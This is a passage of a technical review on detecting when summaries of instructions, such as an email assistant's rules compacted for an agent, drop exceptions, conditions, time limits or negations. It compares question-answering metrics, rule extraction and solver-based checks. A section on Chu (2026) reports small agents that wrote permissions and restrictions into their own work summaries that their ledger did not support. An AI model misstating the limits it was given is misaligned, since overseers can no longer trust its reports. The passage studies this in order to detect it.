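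Here u(q) is the answering model's probability that the summary doesn't answer question q, and W(q) is a weight between 0 and 1 for the question's importance. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The weights come from a model trained on news articles and their human-written summaries, where a question counted as important if the human summary answered it. This makes sense for news, but with instructions it could hide the loss of a rule. Suppose each of the six rules in the email example has one question, and the summary answers all but the one about R2, the ban on deleting. Let u(q) be 0.95 for R2 and 0.05 for the others. With equal weights, recall is 0.80. If the weighting model gives R2 a weight of 0.1 and the others 0.8, recall rises to 0.93 for the same summary. For instructions, it is safer to weight every question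 equally. This would probably lose little, because in Scialom and colleagues' results the learned weights raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 33.1 to 33.5 (out of 100).

Scialom and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of recall. It measures whether the summary gives an answer, so a wrong answer counts as much as a right one. A question written from R5 might be "What should the assistant not mark as read?" The summary says "Mark messages as read", so the answering model could easily find "messages" there, and the summary would then get full credit even though it reverses the ban.

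Combining the two scores also blurs what each one measures. On news summaries, precision alone had a correlation of 46.5 with human ratings of factual consistency, while the combined score had a correlation of 42.0. The separate scores are more useful for finding out what went wrong.

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) returned to checking only for support and tuned each step of the process. On a relabeled version of Laban and colleagues' SummaC benchmark, QAFactEval reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment check tested. By the formula in the previous section, its detection rate was 55.6 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Adding entailment scores and training the combination on labeled examples raised balanced accuracy to 79.5%, so the two methods seem to catch partly different faults.

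These figures are weak evidence of how well the checks detect lost rules. In one of the six datasets, Fabbri and colleagues relabeled summaries with omissions as consistent, because most of them copied true statements from the article. That is reasonable for checking whether the article supports a summary, but flagging an omission then counted as a false alarm.

### Questions that expose a lost condition

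QAGS would probably miss the fault in the email summary. Its question model might turn the sentence about newsletters into "What should the assistant archive?" The summary's answer is "newsletters older than 30 days". An answering model that copies a short span from the source text could return the same words, which would score a perfect 1.

A more careful model might return "newsletters older than 30 days, except those from the legal team". That is ten words, ignoring "the", and the summary's answer consists of five of them, so F1 = 2 × 5 / (10 + 5) = 0.67. For R4, the question could be "What should the assistant not share outside the company?" The answer is "my calendar" in the source text and "the calendar" in the summary, so F1 is again 0.67. A lost exception and a harmless change of wording get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

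Wang, Cho and Lewis expected summarizers that copy sentences from the source to get nearly perfect scores. A summary that shortens instructions by cutting off their exceptions comes close to copying in this way.

The loss becomes obvious when the question describes a situation that the exception covers. The answer to "Should the assistant archive a 40-day-old newsletter from the legal team?" is "no" according to the source text and "yes" according to the summary. This question has to come from the source text because the summary never mentions the legal team. QAGS and QuestEval could not generate this yes-or-no question even from the source text, because they only generate questions whose answer is a noun phrase or named entity.

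The table puts such questions to both texts, with "does not say" as a third possible answer.

| Rule | Question | Answer from the source text | Answer from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Should the assistant archive a 40-day-old newsletter from the legal team? | No | Yes |
| R1 | Should it archive a 40-day-old newsletter from the sales team? | Yes | Yes |
| R2 | May it delete a spam email before I confirm? | No | Does not say |
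| R2 | May it delete the email after I confirm? | Yes | Does not say |
| R3 | May it pay a $900 invoice without asking me? | No | Yes |
| R3 | May it pay a $300 invoice without asking me? | Yes | Yes |
| R4 | May it send my calendar to a client whose meeting is confirmed? | Yes | No |
| R4 | May it send my calendar to a client whose meeting is not confirmed? | No | No |
| R5 | May it mark messages as read? | No | Yes |
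| R6 | Should it reply in English to an email in French? | Yes | Yes |

If every answer is right, the check finds all five faults and does not wrongly flag R6. It also avoids the ambiguity of R3, because on either reading the assistant is not allowed to pay $900 without asking.

The pattern of answers shows what kind of loss occurred. For R1, R3 and R4, the answers differ on one side of the condition and agree on the other, so the summary kept the rule but dropped its limit. For R2, they differ on both sides because the summary omits the whole rule.

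The practical rule is therefore to write questions as test cases on each side of every condition. A rule with several conditions needs fewer questions than one might expect. R1 applies if a newsletter is older than 30 days and doesn't come from the legal team. One test case should meet both conditions, and each of the others should fail exactly one:

- a 40-day-old newsletter from the sales team (meets both)
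- a 40-day-old newsletter from the legal team (fails the condition on the sender)
- a 10-day-old newsletter from the sales team (fails the condition on age)

A 10-day-old newsletter from the legal team would be a poor test because it fails both conditions. If the summary drops one, the other still keeps the newsletter out of the archive, so the answer doesn't change. In general, a rule with n conditions that must all hold needs n + 1 test cases, whereas trying every combination would take 2^n. For conditions with a number, a case exactly at the limit is also useful, because a summary that changes "over $500" to "$500 or more" gives the right answers for $300 and $900 but the wrong one for $500.

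The "Does not say" option is needed mostly for lost rules. Without it, the answering model has to guess whether the assistant may delete email before the user confirms. It may well guess "no", the sensible default, and then the answers match even though the summary has lost R2. Wang and colleagues tested compliance after compaction with two-option questions and corrected for guessing by measuring how often the model chose the compliant option when nobody had stated the constraint.

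The third answer, "does not say", can also cause false alarms. Neither text has an instruction to archive a 10-day-old newsletter, but a model might answer "no" for one text and "does not say" for the other. For questions with "should", the software can treat these answers as the same, since the assistant has no instruction to act in either case. For questions with "may", it must distinguish them, because the difference between a ban and silence reveals the loss of R2.

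Test cases written from the source text can't detect a rule that the summarizer invented, such as "Forward receipts to accounting", so the check also needs some questions written from the summary.

### Errors at each step

A question-answering check has more places to go wrong than an entailment check. Wang, Cho and Lewis examined 400 questions that QAGS had generated for one-sentence news summaries, along with both answers to each:

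- **Writing the question.** 8.75% of the questions made no sense, and another 3% were clear but had no answer in the summary they came from.
- **Answering it.** The model gave a wrong answer from the summary for 1.75% of the questions, but from the article for 32.5%.
- **Comparing the answers.** For 8%, both answers were right but used such different words that F1 failed to match them.

A further 8.25% had no answer in the article, usually because the summary contained an invented fact. Those are successes.

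Most of these errors probably cause false alarms, because a wrong answer from the article rarely matches a right one from the summary. The list doesn't include the questions that QAGS should have generated but didn't, and a check for lost exceptions depends on those questions.

Fabbri and colleagues instead measured the steps by replacing one component of QAFactEval at a time. The full system had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on their validation data. When it took only named entities from the summary and ignored other noun phrases, accuracy fell to 66.4%, mainly because each summary had only about three named entities. The weakest question generator lowered accuracy to 67.0%. Comparing answers by shared words gave 71.7%, and requiring an exact match gave 68.4%. Changing the answering model made little difference, with results between 75.7% and 77.5%.

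Fabbri and colleagues concluded that answering was not the bottleneck, which seems to conflict with the 32.5% of wrong answers in QAGS. This may be because the answering models they tried were all similar, so swapping them doesn't show what a much better one would do. In that comparison, they also kept the same model for deciding whether a text answers the question at all. They used that model to filter out bad questions and to apply a penalty when the article doesn't answer a question, and accuracy fell to 67.4% when they removed both uses. This supports allowing "does not say" as an answer.

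A score averaged over many questions can still be reliable when a fair number of the answers are wrong. But often only one question tests a given exception, so one wrong answer determines whether the check detects that the summary dropped it.

Test cases simplify the comparison because, with three fixed answers, the software only has to check whether the answers are equal. This removes the problem with shared words. It is still unclear whether a model can write the right questions and answer them correctly.

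### Whether models write the right questions

The best evidence on questions about lost information comes from medical texts. In *InfoLossQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 104 clinical trial abstracts in plain language. Linguists compared the two versions and wrote 1,000 questions about what the plain version had lost or made vague, each with an answer from the original. The researchers also gave three language models the same task.

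In the documents examined, GPT-4's questions failed to cover 68.4% of those the linguists wrote. This figure probably overstates how much GPT-4 missed, because the linguists imagined what a patient might want to know and often disagreed about which passages mattered. A list of instructions leaves less room for such disagreement, since every rule in force matters.

False alarms were less of a problem for GPT-4. The plain version fully answered 8.5% of GPT-4's questions, so those questions were not about a loss. For Llama 2, an older open-weight model, the figure was 46.1%. These are shares of questions, not the share of sound summaries that the check would flag. When GPT-4 answered its questions from the original abstract, evaluators rated 94% of the answers as fully correct. GPT-4 was much worse at finding losses than at describing the ones it found.

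Trienes and colleagues also tried a more systematic method. They checked whether the plain version entailed each small fact in the original, and a language model wrote questions about the facts that failed this check. The method found more losses but also raised more false alarms. It covered 42.9% of the human questions at least partly, compared with 31.5% for GPT-4. It produced 16.5 questions per document, compared with 9.6 from the linguists, and the plain version fully answered 25.5% of the method's questions.

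Few of the questions in this study resemble test cases. Only 0.7% of the human-written questions asked whether something was true. Most asked how the researchers did something, what a term meant or how large a quantity was. This suggests that a general request for questions about missing information won't produce many test cases. It doesn't show that models can't write them, because the linguists were writing for curious patients. A prompt for checking instructions should ask for every condition and exception, with one case where it applies and one where it doesn't.

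*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a collection of questions about UK government policies, provides a precedent for this. Each question comes with a short description of someone's situation. For part of the collection, people took questions whose answers depended on a condition and rewrote the situations to include that condition, producing 325 additional questions. Because people did the rewriting, this precedent doesn't show whether a model would do it well.

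### Whether models answer them correctly

An open question can also reveal a lost exception if the answering model mentions the exception unprompted. ConditionalQA tests this ability. In one example, a widow asks whether she can get help with funeral costs but doesn't say where the funeral will be. A complete answer is "yes", provided she is arranging a funeral in the UK.

The models of 2021 did poorly at this. The best one answered 64.9% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while always answering "yes" would have scored 62.2%. When the score also took conditions into account, the models did best by never giving any. People found it difficult too. On questions with conditional answers, they scored 74.7% for the answer alone and 48.3% for the answer with its conditions, though they had little training and answered only 80 questions in all. It is therefore better to state the condition in the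 question than to rely on the answer to include it.

Later models are much better at the yes-or-no questions. In *KGCaRe*, Verma, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o on ConditionalQA without the unanswerable questions. With a plain prompt, it scored 85.9% on the 106 yes-or-no questions with a single correct answer, equivalent to 91 right answers. Its F1 on questions with conditional answers was 48.2, but this is weak evidence that conditions caused the low score, because some of those questions ask for a passage from the document, and GPT-4o scored only 40.3 on passages in general.

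*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares eight models newer than GPT-4o with a dedicated program for checking eligibility. On a section about English-language requirements, based on real UK rules, every frontier model that took the test scored 100%, while the small GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. A small answering model could therefore ruin a check that a stronger one handles easily. However, this section involves only two levels of logic, and the paper's title refers to a collapse on chains of exceptions.

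*SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models apply policies given in the prompt. When the policies included exceptions, most models made more errors on the exceptions than on any other kind of rule. They often applied an exception where it didn't belong because a phrase resembled its condition. In the email example, a model might apply the exception for the legal team to a newsletter from the sales team about a new privacy law. The check would then raise a false alarm, because the summary has no exception to misapply.

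Prerequisites such as "until I confirm" may be harder still. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), they were the hardest pattern for seven of nine models, and two models made errors in more than 56% of these tests. But the models had to write whole replies to customers under several policies at once, so their error rates on a yes-or-no question should be lower.

It is also hard to tell whether a text answers a question at all. Trienes and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o whether the plain version of an abstract answered a given question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed with each other at 0.50 and GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.33. Many of the disagreements were presumably over vague answers, which should be less common in a short list of rules.

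None of these studies gives a detection rate for lost conditions in summarized instructions, but a simple model shows how answering errors affect it. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, independently for the two texts. If the summary is sound, the answers differ when exactly one is wrong:

false-alarm rate per question = 2e(1 − e)

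If the summary has lost the condition, the correct answers differ, and the check finds the loss when both answers are right or both are wrong:

detection rate per question = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

With GPT-4o's error rate of about 14% on ConditionalQA, the check would flag 24% of correctly preserved conditions and 76% of lost ones. With an error rate of 2%, it would flag 4% and 96%. Even at that lower error rate, a sound summary would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm over the ten questions in the table.

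The model's errors on the source and the summary are correlated. If the summary repeats a rule almost word for word, the model will tend to misread both texts in the same way, and the matching errors cause no false alarm. This tendency can also hide a loss. If the summary drops the exception for the legal team and the model overlooks that exception in the source, it answers "yes" from both texts and the check reports nothing.

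Writing down the expected answer with each question helps against this. The writer of a test case knows what the source text is supposed to say, so the software can compare the model's answer from the source text with the expected one before checking the summary. QuestEval has a similar filter that drops questions the model can't answer correctly from the text they came from. For instructions, correcting such a question would be better than dropping it, because dropping it leaves the condition untested. If all the expected answers are right, only the model's errors in answering from the summary can cause a false alarm, and the 33% falls to 18%.

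## Extracting rules from both texts and comparing them

Good test cases cover both sides of every condition, so whoever writes them has to find the conditions first. Rule comparison makes that step explicit. The software turns each text into a list of structured rules and compares the two lists:

1. Split every rule into fields: force, actor, action, object, conditions, exceptions and duration.
2. Normalize the wording, so that "over $500" and "more than 500 dollars" become the same condition.
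3. Match each rule in the source text with the rule in the summary about the same action and object.
4. Compare the matched rules field by field.
5. Report the fields that differ and the rules that have no match.

Matching the two sets of rules finds both the source rules that the summary lost and the rules that the summarizer invented, since neither kind has a match in the other text.

### The six rules in fields

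The tables below leave out the actor, which is always the assistant. They also split R3 into a duty to pay and a duty to ask, on the reading where "but" limits the duty to pay. The source text gives seven entries:

| Rule | Force | Action | Object | Conditions | Exceptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | must | archive | newsletters | older than 30 days | from the legal team | |
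| R2 | must not | delete | any email | | | until the user confirms |
| R3a | must | pay | invoices | | over $500 and the user has not agreed | |
| R3b | must | ask before paying | invoices | over $500 | | |
| R4 | must not | share outside the company | the user's calendar | | the meeting is confirmed | |
| R5 | must not | mark as read | messages | | | |
| R6 | must | reply in English | emails | | | |

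The summary gives five:

| Line | Force | Action | Object | Conditions | Exceptions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | must | archive | newsletters | older than 30 days | | |
| 2 | must | pay | invoices | | | |
| 3 | must not | share outside the company | the user's calendar | | | |
| 4 | must | mark as read | messages | | | |
| 5 | must | reply in English | emails | | | |

Comparing them produces this list:

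- R1 and line 1: the exception for the legal team is missing.
- R2: no matching line.
- R3a and line 2: the exception for large invoices is missing.
- R3b: no matching line.
- R4 and line 3: the exception for confirmed meetings is missing.
- R5 and line 4: the force changed from "must not" to "must".

R6 and line 5 agree in every field. The list contains all five faults and no false alarms, and it shows which words would have to be restored.

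The matching step must ignore force, or it would report R5 as a lost ban plus an invented duty. It must also be able to leave a rule unmatched. Otherwise it would pair R2 with the closest line, perhaps the one about archiving, and report a changed action instead of a lost rule.

The wording of the report matters too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a cloud access policy allows. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. By analogy, "old newsletters from the legal team would now go to the archive" is probably more useful to a reader than "exceptions field empty".

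### Attaching an exception to its rule

The tables assume that each exception sits next to its rule. In the two-sentence version of R1, "Leave anything from the legal team where it is" stands on its own, and a simple extractor would record two separate rules:

r1: newsletter older than 30 days → archive

r2: from the legal team → do not archive

In ordinary logic, these rules contradict each other for a 40-day-old newsletter from the legal team. No action satisfies both, so a solver would derive that no such newsletter can exist. The software needs a way to record that r2 limits r1.

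One option is defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to translate an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into such a logic. Each rule has premises and a conclusion marked as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and a separate list states which rule wins when two conflict. In the newsletter example, the list would contain "r2 beats r1". A conclusion follows only if a rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is defeated. Without the priority, neither "the assistant must archive the newsletter" nor "the assistant must not archive the newsletter" would follow.

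The alternative is to write the exception into the general rule. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, do this with what they call an exclusion:

r1: newsletter older than 30 days, and not from the legal team → archive

r2: from the legal team → do not archive

The two rules can no longer apply to the same email, so they need no priority. This form is better for comparing two texts because the exception becomes a field of the rule it limits, so losing the exception changes that field. With priorities, the software also has to compare the order of precedence, since a summary might keep both rules but drop the wording that sets their priority.

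Chen and colleagues' format also links every part of a rule to a phrase in the original. Each phrase that triggers an exception must appear in the structure, so a program can detect some omissions, such as an "unless" that isn't linked to any rule. An exception without a cue word, like the sentence about the legal team, would presumably be harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 2,290 provisions from laws and company policies. The models were good at finding the relevant phrases but often attached them to the wrong rule. Performance dropped sharply when an exception had its own exception, even among provisions of similar length. *Confidently Wrong* also reports that frontier models fail where two or more levels of "unless" are nested. A user's instructions to an email assistant rarely nest exceptions that deeply, but company policies often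 do.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service, translate a company's policy into logical rules and test a chatbot's answers against them. The translation can fail to attach an exception to the rule it modifies. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues test the service on an airline's refund policy. The policy first states that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists special circumstances in which they do, such as being denied boarding. The software extracted both statements as unconditional rules, so they contradicted each other when a passenger had been denied boarding, and the system labeled the correct answer "impossible". An and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern when an exception is in a different section of the document from its rule.

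### Deciding whether two fields match

Normalization can't cover every wording, so the software must still determine whether "from the legal team" and "sent by Legal" describe the same exception. It can use text similarity, a language model or formal logic.

Similarity measures use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The software then calculates how close two lists are. This works reasonably well for finding the summary line that corresponds to a rule, but poorly for deciding whether the two mean the same thing. For example, "the meeting is confirmed" and "the meeting is not confirmed" have opposite meanings but share a topic and nearly all their words. The same problem arises with "over $500" and "over $5,000".

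A language model can handle both paraphrases and negations, but if asked only whether two rules are equivalent, it may judge by overall impression. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) checks clause by clause whether each statement covers the other. For R1, the model would then check the exception for the legal team separately.

In some systems, the language model is the only safeguard against a lost exception. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes software that translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access policies. A conventional program rejects policies with wrong syntax, contradictions or no effect, and a language model checks whether the policy matches the original wording. If R1 lost its exception in translation, the policy would still pass the conventional program's checks. Relying on the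 language model calls for caution, because the models Vatsa and colleagues tested explained access policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allow.

Formal logic replaces the judgment with a calculation. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that none exist. To test two rules for equivalence, the software asks the solver for a case in which they differ. For R1 the steps are:

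1. Define variables that both rules share. As in the opening example, N stands for an old newsletter, L for the legal team and A for archiving.
2. Write both rules as formulas. The source text gives (N and not L) → A, and the summary gives N → A.
3. Ask the solver to satisfy "not (source = summary)", which is true when exactly one of the two formulas is true.
4. The solver returns N = true, L = true, A = false. Of the eight possible combinations, this is the only one where the formulas differ.
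5. Translate the result back into words: leaving an old newsletter from the legal team where it is complies with the source text but breaks the summary's rule.

If no such case exists, the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the formulas agree in every case, which a limited set of test questions can't prove.

In two further queries, the solver finds a case that satisfies the source rule and breaks the summary's rule, but none that does the reverse. The summary's rule is therefore stricter, as the manual comparison in the opening example showed.

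The solver also finds boundary cases without anyone having to specify them. When "over $500" changes to "$500 or more", it returns exactly $500, a case that a person writing test questions has to remember to include. An and colleagues similarly use a solver to generate test cases for a policy.

Formal logic can also show that two rules mean the same even when their fields differ. Suppose a summary renders R4 as "Share the calendar outside the company only if the meeting is confirmed." An extractor might give this the force "may" and move the confirmed meeting from exceptions to conditions, so a field comparison would report two differences. Write C for "the meeting is confirmed" and S for "the assistant shares the calendar". The source is then not C → not S and the summary is S → C. These are equivalent, so the solver reports no difference.

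All of this depends on how the texts are translated into variables, usually by a language model. If nobody defines L, neither formula includes the legal team, and the solver correctly reports that the formulas are equivalent even though they leave out part of the text. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in its documentation that a "valid" result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture.

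### When the extractor makes mistakes

An extraction error can hide a real loss or create a false one. Suppose the summary omits the exception for the legal team, and the extractor overlooks that exception in the source text. Both entries then read "must archive newsletters older than 30 days", so the list of differences is empty. The list is also empty if the summary changes the exception from the legal team to the sales team and the extractor drops exceptions from both texts.

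The opposite error occurs when the extractor expresses one condition in two ways. A faithful summary might say "unless the client has accepted the meeting" where the source says "unless the meeting is confirmed". If the extractor creates a variable for each phrase, the solver treats them as unrelated and finds a difference that isn't there. Even identical wording doesn't fully prevent this error, because Horner and colleagues found that their models' output varied between runs despite settings meant to keep it the same.

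A small calculation shows how these errors affect the two rates. Let m be the probability that the extractor misses an exception that is in the text. If the summary has lost the exception, the comparison finds the loss only when the extractor finds the exception in the source text:

detection rate per exception = 1 − m

If the summary has kept the exception, a false difference appears when the extractor finds it in only one of the texts. With independent errors:

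false-alarm rate per exception = 2m(1 − m)

If extraction misses 7% of the exceptions in each text, the comparison finds 93% of lost exceptions and wrongly flags 13% of preserved ones. If it misses 20%, the comparison finds 80% and wrongly flags 32%. As with question answering, correlated errors would reduce the false alarms but wouldn't improve detection. Differences in how the two texts phrase a condition cause further false alarms, which these figures don't include.

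The best evidence on false differences comes from a study of laws. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate rules from two Texas codes into formulas, each formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. This resembles comparing a rule with a paraphrase of it, so a high rate of disagreement would suggest that rule comparison often reports false differences. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies a similar test to software requirements.

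The formulas often disagreed. With Claude Opus 4.6, they agreed for 44.7% of 150 traffic rules and 62.3% of 77 hunting and fishing rules. With GPT-5.2, they agreed for 61.3% of the traffic rules and 67.1% of the 76 hunting and fishing rules for which it produced a usable formula. Some of the disagreements were correct because the English version had changed the meaning. Statutes are also harder than instructions to an email assistant. On the other hand, all the formulas had to use one fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms, which should have reduced disagreements over wording.

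Amrollahi and colleagues raised agreement to between 79% and 95% with a repair loop, in which a language model identifies the faulty translation and redoes it, up to three times per rule. Running such a loop across a source text and its summary would be a mistake, because the loop redoes translations until the formulas agree, and a disagreement may be the lost condition that the check is supposed to find. Running it on each text separately before the comparison avoids this problem.

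Twenty-six rules still failed under every repair method with at least one of the models. Exceptions were one of the four recurring reasons. When the model wrote the English version, it turned a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, so the second formula had the opposite meaning. Another was numerical thresholds that depend on something else, because the dependency often disappeared.

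Agreement between the formulas doesn't prove that a translation is right, either. If the first formula drops a condition, the English version lacks it too, and the second formula matches the first. As a separate check, Amrollahi and colleagues ran an entailment model on the original rules and their English versions. Across all their configurations, it classified 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory when the formulas agreed, and 29% when they did not. The entailment model is small and unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is a rough figure, but the gap suggests that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation.

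One remedy is to obtain the second formula by a different method, which is less likely to repeat the same mistake. *FOL-Proof* (2026) does this for single sentences. Its system derives a sentence's possible readings from a formal grammar and accepts a language model's formula only if it is equivalent to one of those readings. If the test is inconclusive, it gives no verdict. Another remedy is to have a person correct the source entries once, then reuse them for every later summary. This is easiest if the software already keeps a running list of the user's constraints.

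Published scores for extraction can make an incomplete result look better than it is. In one of Horner and colleagues' examples, a provision forbids closing a customer's complaint except in four situations. The model extracted the four permissions but not the ban. Their main score is the average of each extracted rule's ratings on five questions, halved if something is missing. Four flawless permissions without the ban would therefore get 0.5, although permissions have little effect when nothing forbids the action. Their strict score, which counts only perfect extractions, is more relevant to finding lost conditions.

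### How well Amazon's checker finds missing conditions

To test Amazon's service, An and colleagues built 377 correct answers and 186 faulty ones from ConditionalQA, the collection of questions about UK government policies. They removed the conditions from 56 of the faulty answers. The others had wrong or contradictory conditions, or belonged to questions that the policy doesn't answer.

The service extracted rules from each policy document without human correction. Three language models then translated each answer into the vocabulary of those rules, and a solver compared the translations. If the translations all agreed, the solver tested whether the answer followed from the rules. Otherwise, the system did not approve the answer. The researchers ran every example three times.

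They report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which sounds nearly perfect. But they define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a system that never approves anything would score 100%. The counts they publish also give the two rates used so far. The table treats every answer that a checker did not approve as flagged:

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
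|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations that must agree | 98.2% | 85.1% | 56.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, with extended thinking | 91.2% | 45.0% | 73.1% |
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 15.6% | 74.7% |

The service found almost every fault, but it also refused to approve 85% of the correct answers. An and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for answers with missing conditions, but a minimum can be calculated from their counts. The three runs contain 168 such answers, and the service wrongly approved only 10 answers of any kind. Even if all 10 had missing conditions, it flagged 158 of the 168, or 94%.

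An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval in banking or healthcare does more harm than a needless referral, and that a flagged answer can be revised or passed to a person. This makes sense for a chatbot, but less for summaries of instructions. Each summary contains several rules, so a person would have to look at nearly every summary.

Much of the problem seems to come from the extracted rules rather than the requirement that three translations agree, because a single translation still gave false alarms for 72% of the correct answers. In the airline case, after people spent several hours correcting the rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct statements, up from 11, and flagged all 18 faulty ones, up from 16. The test was small, and only a third of its examples were held out, so the rest may have influenced the corrections.

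The service checks whether the source text supports the summary, so it would not detect that a summary omits R2. Using it to check coverage would require extracting rules from the summary and testing the source text's rules against them. An and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Comparing with fixed rules instead of a model

Some systems compare the texts using fixed rules instead of a language model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun et al., 2025) describes one for hospital discharge summaries. It splits the summary and the patient's record into facts, each with an entity, attribute, value and time, such as "metoprolol, dosage, 50 mg daily, on discharge". It then uses text similarity to pair each fact in the summary with the closest one in the record, and runs six checks for conflicts.

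Three of the checks are relevant to instructions. The negation check looks for words such as "no", "denies" and "without", and flags a pair of facts if one negates the other. It could find a reversed ban like R5. The presence check tests coverage by looking for important facts in the record that have no counterpart in the summary. The implication check uses medical rules that the researchers supplied as background knowledge. For example, one rule is that pneumonia implies antibiotics, so the check flags a summary that mentions pneumonia without antibiotics. The four fields have no place for a condition stated in the text, so the system could not represent R1's exception.

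Clinicians judged 95.8% of the extracted facts correct and found that the system had captured 92.9% of the facts it should have. All four fields were right in 91.5% of cases. Missing times were a common error, and would matter for an instruction that applies only "until I confirm".

The comparison was less accurate. Zeba and colleagues tested it on 3,786 facts from 104 summaries and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 for recognizing supported facts. The system flagged 69.5% of the unsupported facts, but it also wrongly flagged 17.7% of the supported ones, an average of almost five false alarms per summary. These rates cover only facts that appear in the summaries, so they don't measure how often the presence check finds an omission.

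The paper also reports that removing the presence check, or any other single check, lowers both precision and recall. The drop in recall is hard to explain, because a fact counts as supported only if it passes every check, so removing one should let at least as many supported facts pass. Until someone explains the drop, the reported contribution of each check is not a safe guide to which checks are worth having.

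In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) shows that fixed rules can raise many false alarms even when the record they check against is exact. Chu studied small open-weight agents that summarized their own work during compaction. Each task had a permissions ledger listing which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. A rule-based program compared every policy sentence in a summary with the ledger and the user's request, and flagged unsupported authorizations and restrictions.

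Two AI readers then examined flagged summaries, and Chu counted a flag as confirmed only if both agreed with it. They confirmed 39 of 289 flags (13%) for unsupported authorizations. Most of the rejected flags were on correct statements, for example that an allowed action needed no approval or that a request was still pending. For restrictions, the readers confirmed 64 of 87 flags (74%) on the tasks Chu had used to tune the program, but only 76 of 235 (32%) on new tasks. A program may therefore be much less accurate on new instructions than on those used to tune it.

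The AI readers may have been too strict. Chu reread 60 of the items without AI tools and accepted 12 that the readers had not confirmed. The low shares also partly reflect how rare the fault was. In the last of the three main sets of runs, the program flagged 102 of 2,138 summaries for unsupported authorizations, and the readers confirmed 15. The other 87 amount to a false-alarm rate of only about 4%, but they still far outnumber the confirmed faults.

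Chu's program looked for rules the agent had invented, not rules it had lost. The readers saw only summaries that the program had flagged, so its detection rate is unknown even for invented rules. Its errors are still relevant here because the ledger, one side of the comparison, was correct by design, and the program failed mainly in interpreting the sentences of the summary. A check for lost conditions would have the same difficulty unless it listed the facts from the source text alone and looked each one up in the summary.

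## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

Almost no published detection rates come from summarized instructions, so anyone who wants to rely on a check has to test it on their own texts. This requires summaries known to have lost a condition, negation or exception, intact summaries for comparison, and a threshold.

### Making test pairs by editing

Researchers often create known faults by editing good summaries. *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) starts from a summary that a person has confirmed is faithful. A language model makes many small changes to it, and annotators decide whether each edited version still agrees with the source. The researchers drop borderline cases, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use. In *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024), the model specifies which words to replace and with what, and software makes the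 substitution, so nothing else in the summary changes.

*Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) uses material closer to instructions, because its source texts are how-to articles from wikiHow. It uses edited summaries to train checkers rather than to test them. In one version of the method, a language model summarizes an article faithfully and then plants a specific type of error in each sentence. The five types are a wrong action or object, a wrong subject, a wrong circumstance (such as time or place), a wrong link or order between clauses, and information from outside the article. A circumstance error might change "older than 30 days" to "older than 10 days". All five types alter or add something, and none consists of deleting an "unless" clause, so a test for lost exceptions needs another type of edit.

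Their results also show that a model can be bad at planting errors. The trained checkers gained an average of 7.2 points of balanced accuracy when a model with 7 billion parameters did the editing, compared with 9.6 points when the model had 72 billion. A failed edit does more direct damage in a test set, because it leaves an example with the wrong label.

For instructions, the procedure could look like this:

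1. Write a faithful summary and compare it with the source text rule by rule.
2. Delete or change one clause and leave the rest alone.
3. Confirm that the edited summary really lacks the clause and still reads naturally.
4. Keep the intact version as a twin.
5. Repeat this for each kind of loss, often enough to calculate a separate detection rate for each.

A faithful summary of the six email rules might read: "Archive newsletters older than 30 days unless they come from the legal team. Delete nothing until the user confirms. Pay invoices, but ask first above $500. Share the calendar outside the company only for confirmed meetings. Leave messages unread. Reply in English." One summary can produce many test cases:

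| Kind of edit | Rule | Text after the edit | Should the check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | R1 | Archive newsletters older than 30 days. | Yes |
| Lost condition | R1 | Archive newsletters unless they come from the legal team. | Yes |
| Lost time limit | R2 | Delete nothing. | Yes |
| Reversed negation | R5 | Mark messages as read. | Yes |
| Lost rule | R2 | (sentence deleted) | Yes |
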